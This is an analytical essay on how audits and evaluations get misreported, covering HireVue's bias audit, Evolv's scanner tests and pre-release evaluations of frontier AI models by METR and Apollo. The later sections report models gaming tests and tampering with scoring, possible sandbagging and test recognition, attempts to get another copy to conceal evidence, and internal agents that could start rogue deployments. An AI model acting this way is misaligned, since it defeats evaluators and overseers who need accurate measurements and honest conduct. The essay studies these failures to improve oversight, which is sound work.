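Checking the claim took more effort than it should have. VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed* reports that readers had to sign a legal agreement before they could open the eight-page report. HireVue nevertheless described the report as publicly available. The company's 2025 statement links to the press release for more information on the audit, so a buyer looking for the caveats has to go through that favourable summary first.

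The sharpest critic was Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution, a think tank. In *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, Engler accuses HireVue of misrepresenting the audit and suggests that under clear standards it might count only as "a case study or review". Engler contrasts it with an audit of Pymetrics, another hiring-software company, by researchers at Northeastern University. They analysed data and source code for seven models, some chosen at random, and kept the right to publish. Pymetrics paid for that audit too, but did so before it knew the results.

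Kevin Parker, then HireVue's chief executive, rejected the charge of misrepresentation. ORCAA, which had written the caveats, was best placed to settle the matter, but O'Neil told The Markup that she could not comment on the audit. Her colleague Jacob Appel told VentureBeat that any fault in how HireVue released the results was connected with the lack of legal standards for audits. His point about the industry is reasonable, but a one-sentence public statement from ORCAA about the word "representative" would have helped buyers more.

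HireVue now uses the old finding to support a much broader claim than it did in 2021. Its 2025 statement lists four kinds of outside audit and concludes that they "have confirmed a very high level of fairness". One of the four examined the company's procedures, and its two recommendations were about recording customers' approvals and linking assessments to job databases. Another examined whether the assessments met the standards of workplace psychology. Both are useful, but as HireVue describes them, neither measured how the software treats different groups.

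HireVue updates its models about once a year, so by late 2025 it had probably updated them around five times since ORCAA's work. It now scores interviews on 19 competencies. Its 2026 guide also covers an automated interviewer built on OpenAI's language models, which a 2020 audit of early-career assessments could not have covered. In the guide, HireVue answers "Yes" to the question "Has Hirevue been independently audited for bias?" and puts the ORCAA quotation first. It adds that third parties audit the company for bias every year. A buyer should ask for the latest audit and the list of models it covered.

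### What the testers found about Evolv's scanner

Evolv's Express scanner uses electromagnetic fields and AI to detect weapons as people walk through carrying their bags. The company sold it as a faster and more accurate alternative to metal detectors. Over 800 US schools had one by late 2024, according to the FTC, and schools made up half of Evolv's business.

In 2021 the National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), a US body that advises stadiums, tested the Express scanner at a football ground in Columbus, Ohio. NCS4's public report is 25 pages long and the full, private version is 52, according to Keller (2025), *FTC Settlement with Stadium Security Company Evolv Technologies*. BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned* reports that in the public version Express scored 2.84 out of 3 and detected many types of gun every time. In the private version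 it scored 1.3 out of 3 for large knives, having missed 42% of them in 24 walk-throughs. Keller reports that it also missed two small handguns.

Twenty-four walk-throughs are too few to estimate the miss rate precisely. If the scanner missed ten of 24 knives, its true miss rate under those conditions could plausibly be from about 24% to 61%. Even a miss rate of about 24% would matter to a school that bought the scanner to keep knives out.

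A single overall score is a poor way to report results like these. A product that scores a perfect 3 on nine measures and 1.3 on a tenth averages 2.83, and a head teacher cannot tell from that average that the low score was for knives.

The private report became public through IPVM's *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results*, which drew on more than 1,000 pages of documents. IPVM, a research firm that covers security equipment, had obtained some of them under freedom of information law and shared them with the BBC. According to IPVM, Evolv paid for the test, devised the criteria, and edited the report through at least 14 drafts, and neither party disclosed the payment. IPVM was not a neutral observer, since Evolv had refused to let it test the scanner, but the tracked changes it describes name the Evolv executives who made the deletions.

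Evolv had advertised NCS4 as "a trusted, fully independent third party". If IPVM's account is right, the test was closer to first-party work in the ISO/IEC sense, and both "third party" and "fully independent" were wrong. IPVM's *Smart Metal / "Weapon" Detectors Tutorial* notes that Evolv also required confidentiality agreements from people who wanted to see the full report. Keeping the details confidential is reasonable, as it is with penetration tests, because a list of the knives a scanner misses would help somebody plan an attack. But that does not explain why buyers could not learn from the public version that knives were a problem at all.

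In a press release of 20 February 2024, Evolv similarly named the UK's National Protective Security Authority among testers who had found Express "highly effective" at detecting weapons. The BBC found that the agency does not do this kind of testing. Silicon UK quotes Evolv as saying that, after talking to the agency, it had changed the wording "to better reflect the process taken".

Schools also differ from stadiums in what people carry. In October 2022 a student carried a seven-inch knife past an Evolv scanner and stabbed another student with it. Staff then raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%, according to the FTC. NBC Chicago found that schools in Rockford, Illinois, had spent more than $2.5 million on scanners that detected five knives but repeatedly reacted to laptops. Keller, summarising NBC's investigation, reports more than 85,000 false alarms for laptops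 between August 2023 and April 2024. If that figure and the five knives come from the same schools, there were about 17,000 false alarms for laptops for every knife detected. Few people take a laptop to a football match, so schools would have learned little about these false alarms from even a complete and honest stadium test.

Of the five limits, selection did the most damage, because Evolv influenced both who tested the scanner and which results the public saw. The public report also didn't tell readers whether Express detects knives. NCS4 knew the full results and could have corrected Evolv's advertising at any time, but journalists corrected it instead, followed by the FTC about three years after the test.

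### The FTC's case against Evolv

In November 2024, the FTC sued Evolv and settled the case. *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) summarises the two charges. The first was that Evolv had made false or unsupported claims about what Express could do. The second was that Evolv had called the testing in the NCS4 report independent without disclosing that it had helped design the experiment, worked with NCS4 to remove negative information, and sponsored lunches at NCS4's conferences.

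Evolv neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The court order, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), bars the company from making misleading claims about detection, false alarms, labour costs, and "testing, or the results of any testing". For each claim, Evolv must have evidence that is sufficient when considered "in light of the entire body of relevant and reliable evidence". This rule is useful against selective quotation, because a company can no longer rely on a favourable public report alone when it also holds an unfavourable private one.

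The order also let some schools cancel contracts they had signed between April 2022 and June 2023. It excluded schools that had bought 15 or more scanners, had added more after using the first ones for over 45 days, or had tried the product for at least 30 days before buying. The FTC presumably reasoned that these schools knew what they were getting. But schools mostly learn about false alarms from a trial, because staff see every laptop that sets off the scanner but not the knives it misses.

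The schools that could cancel also learned little about knives from the notice they received. The FTC set its exact wording, which says that the agency had called some of Evolv's marketing claims misleading and links to the case. It doesn't mention NCS4 or any detection rate. Schools that cancelled owed nothing for the remaining term but got no refund. Ferguson explains that a Supreme Court decision limits this type of case to future conduct, and that even the right to cancel was "on the very edge" of the FTC's authority.

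Evolv then interpreted the settlement in its own favour. SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry* (2024) quotes the company as pleased that the FTC "did not challenge the fundamental effectiveness of our technology". According to Ferguson, however, the complaint alleged that Express "failed to reliably detect guns and knives at average sensitivity settings", which appears to challenge exactly that. The court did not rule on either account, and a settlement over advertising does not establish how well a scanner works.

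Many customers stayed with Evolv. Hunterbrook's *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action* reports that schools kept their scanners while a new chief executive tried to rebuild trust. The company has separately admitted misreporting revenue, and several executives have left. Investors have also sued it in a class action, which the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse listed as ongoing in July 2025.

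### Certificates for managing AI

AI companies can also obtain a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures an organisation uses to handle the risks of its AI. Certification auditors check that the organisation has such a system and follows it, but they do not measure how a model behaves.

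Suppose Larkfield obtains this certificate. The auditors could confirm that it assesses the risk of its billing assistant giving patients a wrong payment date, that a named manager is responsible for that risk, and that somebody reviews it every quarter. Larkfield would still get the certificate if it had decided, through the proper procedure, that one wrong date in 50 is acceptable. If its sales page then reads "ISO 42001-certified AI", a hospital will probably take the certificate as evidence about the assistant's answers. The wording makes a review of how an organisation manages risk look like a review of how large its product's risk is.

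Certificates of this kind have one advantage over tests. A test result starts to go out of date when the company next updates the model, but a well-run management system covers how the company makes updates. A hospital could reasonably want both a test result and a certificate.

A list of certificates can also leave out what each one covers. HireVue's 2026 guide gives the company's security credentials in two answers. The first lists "FedRAMP Moderate", an approval under the US government's scheme for cloud services, without stating its scope. The second limits it to "applicable GovCloud customers and services". A private employer that read only the first answer could easily assume that the approval covered the service it was buying.

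In principle, companies that misdescribe a management certificate are easier to correct than HireVue or Evolv were. The international rules for certification bodies forbid clients to use the certifier's mark in any way that suggests a product itself conforms, and they require the certifier to act against misleading references to a certificate. ORCAA and NCS4 worked under no comparable rule. But the certified company still pays the certifier for the next audit, so a hospital that wants to know what Larkfield's certificate covers should ask to see the scope printed on it.

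## Short evaluations of frontier models before release

HireVue's automated interviewer runs on language models that OpenAI built. Before releasing a new frontier model, OpenAI and its competitors often give outside organisations a few days or weeks to test it. The developer then summarises the results in a system card, a published document that describes the model's testing and safeguards. The testers mostly look for abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as breaking into well-defended networks or doing AI research without human help. Even if the underlying model did well on such a test, a hospital would learn almost nothing from it about whether Larkfield's assistant gives patients the right payment date.

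METR, a research nonprofit, has done this work since 2023. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports up to September 2026. Twelve were produced in partnership with the developer, and the other three covered the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, without company involvement. METR accepts no payment for evaluations, so it lacks the financial incentive that distorted the Gujarat pollution audits. But it can't test an unreleased model unless the developer lets it.

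### What an outside evaluator receives

In June 2026, OpenAI gave METR access to its new flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for evaluation (METR, 2026). METR used the final version and a "railfree" one, presumably without the usual safety restrictions, through an API, which lets outsiders' programs send requests to a model on the developer's servers. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI also provided a guide to setting up Codex, its software for coding agents, and answers to a questionnaire about risk.

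METR has often had less to work with. In February 2025, one week before GPT-4.5's release, METR received an earlier checkpoint of the model (a version saved partway through development).

Access to an unrestricted version matters because evaluators can mistake a refusal for an inability. OpenAI's system card for o3, a model released in April 2025, describes a test of questions about making biological weapons. A version trained to answer even unsafe requests scored above 20% in every category, while the versions intended for release refused every step of operational planning. An evaluator with only a release version could have recorded a zero for planning, and would not have learned what the model could do for someone who got past the refusals.

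Even when testers have the right version of a model, a weak result may reflect weak elicitation, meaning that they did too little to bring out the model's best performance. Results depend heavily on the harness, the software that supplies the model with prompts, tools, memory and retries. A model that can't run its own code may fail a programming task that it would have solved after seeing one error message. Results also depend on the number of attempts, and OpenAI allowed 12 at each hacking exercise when it tested o3. A model with a 10% chance of success per attempt would solve an exercise about 72% of the time if given 12 attempts.

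Testers can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on examples of the task. This takes time and, if the model is unreleased, the developer's cooperation.

### Why "no dangerous capability found" is a lower bound

As with flaws, failing to find an ability doesn't prove that it is absent, because somebody else might use the model better:

best result in the tests ≤ best result anyone could get from the model

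Testers have time to try only some of the prompts, harnesses, tools and rounds of fine-tuning that a determined user might try. In the o3 card, OpenAI accepts that its evaluations "represent a lower bound for potential capabilities", and that better methods could bring out behaviour that neither it nor its outside partners had seen. In 2024, METR found that an earlier model, o1-preview, did not exceed the best public model it had tested, but said it "could not confidently upper-bound" o1-preview's capabilities.

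According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card for an August update, the company tested capabilities at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound". That description is too strong, because maximum effort is only the highest value of one setting. A better harness or some fine-tuning could still produce a higher score.

Small samples also make results uncertain. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved none of the nine hacking challenges it was given from the hardest tier used by Irregular, an AI security lab. If the nine were a random sample of challenges in that tier, a model able to solve 28% of the tier would still fail all nine about one time in 20.

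A model's score is a lower bound on its ability only if its successes are genuine. A model that finds the answer online or tampers with the scoring can score above its real ability.

A safety margin is evaluators' best answer to the objection that, by this reasoning, no evaluation could ever reassure anyone. If a model remains far below the dangerous level after testers have tried hard to draw out its abilities, a technique they missed is unlikely to close the gap. Readers therefore need to know how hard the testers tried and how far below that level the model remained, and "no dangerous capability found" includes neither. In the first Larkfield example, if weak elicitation had cut the detection rate from 70% to 30%, the chance of a serious flaw after a clean review would have been about 27% instead of 24%.

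### GPT-4

Before releasing GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, OpenAI gave early access to a team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) that later became METR. The news site Mezha reported on 15 March that the team had tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. ARC received several early versions of the model but not the final one, and it could not fine-tune any of them.

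OpenAI disclosed these limits in full. It wrote in its system card, which *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes at length, that the final version had better problem-solving and a longer context length (the amount of text a model can take in at once). Both were relevant to what had held the earlier versions back, which made the test result less reassuring about the released model. OpenAI added that ARC would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could make "a reliable judgment" of the launched model's risky capabilities. HireVue, by contrast, left out its auditor's warning that the case might not be representative.

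Mezha's article also kept both limits. According to METR, ARC published its own update on 17 March, so for the first three days the public had only OpenAI's account of the evaluation, which in this case was a good one.

Some people came to think of METR as an auditor. METR corrected them in 2024 in *Clarifying METR’s Auditing Role*, writing that it should not be considered to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude, the Anthropic model it had tested in the same period. It called both projects informal pilots or research collaborations. A confidentiality agreement covered all the work, and METR had no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody had formally expected the results to affect the decision to release. METR also lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation.

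The misunderstanding arose even though the system card and at least some press coverage had stated the limits correctly. "An outside group tested GPT-4 for dangerous abilities" is short and true, and people can repeat it without having read the card. Unlike HireVue's auditor, METR issued a correction, which was useful because METR, as the evaluator, was best placed to explain what the work had been.

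### o3

OpenAI released o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, on 16 April 2025. METR's evaluation, which OpenAI summarises in the system card, took 15 days. METR estimated that o3 succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person about an hour and a half. This figure, called a time horizon, measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long o3 can work before failing.

METR also caught o3 gaming its tests in roughly 1% of all attempts. The rate varied widely between tasks, and on one of them the model interfered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs. METR scored these runs as zero. It did not think the results showed that o3 posed significant catastrophic risks.

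METR stated in its report that it had relatively little time and used simple harnesses. OpenAI's summary gives the length as 15 days without calling that short, and it doesn't describe the harnesses. But it includes METR's more important warning, that testing a model's capabilities only after training lets outsiders give "limited safety assurances", and it mentions that firmer assurances might have to account for known gaps in elicitation. A careful reader of the card would understand that the evaluation was limited, but not that METR considered its own methods basic.

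The card is less clear about which version METR tested. OpenAI introduces the outside tests by writing that assessors received early checkpoints "as well as the final launch candidate models". A few lines later, it writes that METR evaluated earlier checkpoints. Both statements may be accurate, but quoting only the first would give the impression that METR had tested the model OpenAI released.

Press coverage at the time focused on how rushed the testing was. TechBriefly (2025) wrote that testers had six months with GPT-4 but under a week with o3, and that they had found some of GPT-4's concerning capabilities only after two months. If that is right, a two-week evaluation would have missed them. But TechBriefly was relaying other outlets' reports, and the sources were anonymous. METR had 15 days, so not every tester had under a week. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied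 that the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that a former technical employee had criticized testing checkpoints instead of final models as bad practice. OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. That may have been true of o3, but outsiders who receive only the checkpoint can't confirm it. OpenAI had itself reported a relevant difference for GPT-4.

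### GPT-5.6 Sol

By June 2026, METR had the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, the unrestricted version and the model's raw reasoning. It still couldn't produce a usable measurement because the model cheated too often. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits faults in the test environment or uses methods the task forbids. By this definition, GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with the same harness.

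METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| How METR counted the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

Each method of scoring cheating attempts has a fault. Counting them as failures can make the estimate too low, because the model might also have been able to do the task honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Excluding them avoids both errors, but left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* notes that only five of the suite's 228 tasks were designed to take a person 16 hours or more, so a few disputed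 results can change the estimate a lot.

METR did not consider any of the three figures "a robust measurement", but it still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which suggested that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. This is a reasonable judgement by people who know the field, but it did not come from METR's own tests.

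The safety margin had also shrunk since o3. Suppose that a model could automate AI research only if it could complete projects that take a skilled person a month, or about 170 hours. This threshold is invented. o3's time horizon would have been over 100 times too short, and a better harness would hardly have closed that gap. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon would be about 15 times too short by the lowest estimate and long enough by the highest. The comparison is rough because METR used different versions of its test suite for the two models.

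### Which limits reached the reader

OpenAI's summary in the June system card includes METR's most important caveat, that it did not consider the result robust because the model cheated unusually often. OpenAI also disclosed there that METR's final judgement drew on results and incident reports from OpenAI. These disclosures suggest that OpenAI was not trying to hide an awkward evaluation.

The summary leaves out the three estimates, so its readers can't tell that the uncertainty spans a factor of more than 20. It also includes an explanation that METR did not give, OpenAI's belief that the cheating may reflect improved instruction following and training to make the model more persistent. OpenAI labels this as its own view, but it introduces the passage as a summary of METR's report, so a hurried reader could attribute the explanation to METR. METR's post refers to "overt undesirable propensities",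 including cheating and concealing misbehaviour.

OpenAI opened the card with the five most important things to know about the models' safety, and METR's failed measurement was not among them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the version for general release on 9 July, has six such points and again omits it. The first point in both cards does warn that GPT-5.6 goes beyond what the user intended more often than its predecessor, "though absolute rates remain low". Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* gives the rate as about one in 400 coding tasks taken from OpenAI's own staff. At that rate, somebody who gave the model 20 such tasks every working day would have cause to object strongly about once every four weeks.

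OpenAI's introduction also makes a stronger claim than METR does. OpenAI's risk framework has a "High" level and a "Critical" level above it. OpenAI states that none of the GPT-5.6 models reaches High for AI self-improvement, while METR concluded only that GPT-5.6 Sol does not reach Critical. OpenAI had its own tests to support the stronger claim, but a reader who knows that METR evaluated the model for this risk could easily think METR had endorsed that claim.

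The launch wording was mostly about performance. In *GPT-5.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's description of Sol as "a step function better than GPT-5.5". METR's view that the model was not far beyond the state of the art is compatible with this because OpenAI was comparing Sol with its own previous model, while METR was considering models from every developer. Mowshowitz also quotes OpenAI's acknowledgment that "No single safeguard is sufficient" against determined misuse.

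Journalists reported the measurement problem accurately. Transformer and The Decoder both gave the range of 11.3 to over 270 hours and explained that METR didn't trust either end of it. The technology news site eWeek (2026) gave all three estimates and added that the evaluation doesn't show that the model can reliably do 270 hours of human work. The table compares these articles with METR's post and the two parts of OpenAI's card.

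| Limit | METR's post | OpenAI's summary of METR | OpenAI's headline points | Press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No robust measurement | Stated | Stated | Omitted | All three articles |
| Estimates from 11.3 to over 270 hours | Stated | Omitted | Omitted | All three articles |
| Judgement relied on results from OpenAI | Stated | Stated | Omitted | eWeek only |
| Cheating record applies to one harness | Stated | Omitted | Omitted | eWeek only |
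| OpenAI had to approve the post | Stated | Omitted | Omitted | None |
| OpenAI could have blocked some conclusions | Stated | Omitted | Omitted | None |

Reporters mentioned that the model cheated too much for anyone to measure it, but left out the terms of the confidentiality agreement, which made a less interesting story. Transformer and The Decoder both called the evaluators or the evaluation "independent". METR used the word too, but it put a note on independence at the top of its post, and none of the three articles mentions that note.

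The product name also soon became ambiguous. On 6 August OpenAI put an updated GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT, while Codex and ChatGPT Work kept the previous version. OpenAI labels the two "August" and "July" in its system card, which is good practice. But if a writer says that METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol without adding that it did so in June, readers may assume the evaluation covers whichever version they are using.

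### OpenAI's right to block conclusions

METR states at the top of its post that it worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement and that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text. According to a footnote, METR and OpenAI had an informal understanding that the review would check for confidential material and not judge METR's conclusions about safety. METR did not change its conclusions, takeaways or tone because of the review, and it was free to publish anything that depended only on public information. But OpenAI "would have had the legal right" to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore asks readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

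OpenAI did not use this right, but the right would be less of a concern if it had only let the company suppress the whole post. A reader could then draw the same conclusion from one reassuring report by one evaluator whether or not the developer would have suppressed a worrying one. The reader would only have to be careful when no report appeared, since that might mean bad news.

OpenAI's right was broader because it could have blocked particular conclusions and allowed the rest to be published. Suppose evaluators reached a worrying conclusion from private information in 10 of 100 evaluations, and developers removed it every time. All 100 published reports could then look reassuring, and readers could not tell which ten had a conclusion removed. An evaluator who expects a conclusion to be blocked may also word it more mildly or not pursue it.

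OpenAI could restrict the most useful information, including the accounts of internal incidents that METR used to judge how well the company catches misbehaviour. To the extent that the benchmark scores OpenAI provided were also not public, the company could have blocked METR's main judgement about automated research.

For this evaluation, METR's statement that nothing important changed is fairly strong evidence. METR has a reputation to protect, and OpenAI let it publish an unflattering result with a footnote about OpenAI's power over the text. But the assurance covers only one post, and an informal understanding doesn't bind OpenAI next time, when the findings might be worse.

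METR defends part of the arrangement. Developers can share more technical detail if they know it will stay confidential, and METR considers it very reasonable for them to check a report for trade secrets. It also called the evaluation "an excellent step forward", because evaluators can try new methods without first negotiating a formal oversight role. The terms had clearly improved since 2023, when METR had no right to disclose its findings. METR's request to readers is consistent with this defence, because an evaluation can be good research even if it does not provide oversight.

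### When a model recognises a test

Unlike a smart contract, a language model may behave differently when it is being tested. Its answers depend on everything in the prompt, and an artificial task often contains signs that it is a test. If the model then behaves better than usual, or deliberately underperforms (called sandbagging), evaluators may be wrong about how it acts outside tests.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive the people in charge of them, tested GPT-5.6 Sol for deception, scheming and sabotage. According to OpenAI's summary, Apollo found no evidence that the model posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than earlier models. In 16% of Apollo's samples, the model wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. The figure for a checkpoint of GPT-5.5 was 43%.

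The lower figure has two possible explanations, because Apollo could count only the cases in which the model put its suspicion into words:

share of samples that mention a test = share in which the model recognises a test × share of those in which it writes this down

GPT-5.6 Sol may have recognised tests less often than GPT-5.5. If both models wrote down their suspicions equally often, recognition fell by nearly two thirds. But if both recognised 60% of the tests, GPT-5.5 mentioned it in about 72% of those cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in about 27%, so the evaluators saw fewer signs of recognition even though it hadn't declined. The 16% figure is consistent with either explanation. To its credit, OpenAI includes this caveat in its summary. The trade site Forkast repeated the caveat but made the small error of attributing OpenAI's paraphrase to the evaluator, Apollo.

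According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's own tests showed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning more often than its predecessor about how somebody might grade it. The two results are compatible, because a model can think about a grader without ever writing that it is in a test. "Awareness of testing" covers more than one behavior, so a single percentage for it depends heavily on what the evaluators counted.

Apollo also found signs that the model wasn't good at this kind of reasoning. In one assessment of sandbagging, it was completely wrong about the purpose of the test in about 70% of samples. In another, Apollo gave the model an incentive to answer incorrectly, and its accuracy did not drop. Transformer warns that when testers find no evidence of misalignment, they may soon be unable to tell whether they are testing "a really good liar". Apollo's results suggest that GPT-5.6 Sol had not reached that point. Mowshowitz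 is less reassured. He argues that a capable model would see through an obvious incentive to fail and answer correctly in order to pass. A model that misjudges what the graders want could also score below its real ability without anyone recognising this as sandbagging.

If a model recognises a test, this affects its capability results differently from its behaviour results. If the model holds back, its capability score is still a lower bound, but a looser one. Behaviour results are harder to interpret because the error can go either way. A model might behave well because it suspects somebody is watching, or cheat more freely because it treats an artificial task as a game. METR believes that prompts and exact task wording can also influence how often a model cheats.

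METR found some reassurance in how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved. OpenAI's monitoring had caught the model's misconduct, and OpenAI had reported it, so METR thinks the company would probably also notice worse tendencies, such as systematically seeking power. Mowshowitz calls this spin and stresses that the model cheated even when it was likely to be caught. METR's argument also assumes that the same monitoring would catch skilful misconduct, which catching clumsy misconduct can't confirm. The incidents OpenAI reported did include attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence, so the monitoring catches some attempts at concealment, but nobody outside the company can say what share.

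METR writes that it could become more concerned if the next model misbehaves much less, because the model may be better behaved or may have learned to avoid detection. A clean result would then be hard to interpret even if the evaluators had plenty of time and access to the final version of the model.

One partial remedy is to make tests harder for models to recognize. OpenAI takes past ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this, removes the last reply and has the new model write another. These real conversations give the model fewer signs that it is being tested. But the method covers only the kinds of request that people made to the previous model, and it replaces only the final reply. OpenAI also runs it in-house, on data that outside evaluators usually can't see. METR concludes that a traditional evaluation before release can't establish whether models are learning to evade monitoring,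 because that would take deep access to the developer's internal systems. Some newer company-wide assessments have begun to provide this access.

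## Assessments with deeper access to AI companies

Since late 2025, a few evaluators have read AI companies' internal documents, questioned their staff and studied models that the public can't use. They can examine more of a company than a pre-release test allows, take longer, and start before a model is finished, so several of the usual limits are less severe. But the companies keep much of the evidence confidential, so the public has to trust the evaluators' interpretation of it.

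### Reviewing a developer's argument

Anthropic publishes risk reports arguing that its Claude models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. *Updates*, the news page of the nonprofit METR, lists five METR reviews of these reports between October 2025 and November 2026. In such a review, the developer writes the argument and chooses the evidence, and the reviewer judges whether the evidence supports the conclusion, whereas in an independent assessment the evaluator picks the questions and builds its own argument.

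Suppose Larkfield writes a paper arguing that its billing assistant can't leak patients' records because a filter checks every answer. A reviewer could discover that Larkfield tried the filter on only 30 questions, but might never learn that Larkfield's support staff can read whole conversations, since the paper doesn't mention them. Someone who started by asking how a record could leave the company would be more likely to find this out, if Larkfield let them investigate.

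METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was the first of the five. Anthropic had argued that two of its models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, and METR agreed. Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR knew what the public version left out. But METR had to assume that many of Anthropic's answers were in good faith, and it did not think the process would work if a developer tried to manipulate it. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 and found that it generally presented its evidence clearly.

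The review METR published on 8 May 2026 would be easy to misquote. It covers a section of Anthropic's February risk report, which argued that Opus 4.6 and Anthropic's less capable models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this. Anthropic had relied on a survey about how people used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer options and the framing, and had found in earlier research that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". In its argument, it overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before automating all of it.

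METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone, but by May it had better evidence, including its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. It is therefore accurate to say either that METR agreed the risk was very low or that it found Anthropic's evidence inadequate, and a company would naturally prefer to quote the first. The second is more informative about Anthropic's next model, because Anthropic will also have to judge that model's risk before much outside evidence exists.

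METR wrote two versions of this review. The original covers the report as METR received it, and the updated version covers changes that METR expected Anthropic to make. METR recommends the original, which is sensible because someone who sees only the corrected version can't tell how much the reviewer had to correct. Smart contract audits should list flaws that the client has since fixed for the same reason.

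METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also lists private material that METR carried over from its March review. The material included five passages missing from the public version of the Opus 4.6 report, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark where such material informed its conclusions.

### Building an independent one

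On 5 November 2026, METR published both a review of an Anthropic report and an independent assessment of the same subject, so readers can compare the two approaches.

METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic wrote in its public report in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic considered this estimate more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators,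 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's public wording was defensible, but only someone with the private version could tell how borderline the judgment was. METR's correction did not come out until almost four months after the date of the models it concerned.

For the independent assessment, METR tried to measure how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. Between 12 August and 29 October, it received internal training data and benchmark scores for unreleased models, and it interviewed researchers. Most of the METR team concluded that by October, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. They also estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the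 speedup.

METR had sole control of its methods and conclusions, but much of its evidence came from Anthropic, the company it was assessing. It worked from Anthropic's records and what the company's staff told it. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received access to try the unreleased models itself.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by disclosing that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk and say whether its findings depended significantly on redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

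The redactions matter more because, as METR writes, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another competent team might have settled on 1.5 instead of 2 from the same data, and outsiders can't check which reading is better. METR acknowledges that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Nothing suggests that Anthropic used the redactions to get a more reassuring conclusion, since METR's estimate was less reassuring than the company's own statement in August. Anthropic said it redacted the information because it could help other AI developers move faster. Anyone worried about the speed of AI development may find that a better reason than ordinary commercial secrecy, but they can't judge how much Anthropic needed to redact without seeing the evidence.

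### The Frontier Risk Report

METR had tried a broader kind of assessment earlier in the year. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether the AI agents that developers use internally could escape human control. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, each giving METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. Each company also shared private information about what the models could do, how it used and monitored AI, and how fast it was progressing.

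The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026 and examined companies rather than a single model about to be released. Reviews tied to a release can come long after a company starts using the model internally, and their results become outdated. METR wants to repeat the assessment periodically, which would help with both problems.

METR first wrote a private report for each company. After the companies approved the non-public information it could disclose, METR wrote a public report. The companies had no right to approve this report, but they received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or added information in response to their comments. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not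 have made them highly robust.

In its statement on redactions, METR writes that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. Having this statement is much better than having none, but it relies on METR's judgement of what was important, which METR describes as subjective. The companies also removed some interesting supporting details without a note in the text.

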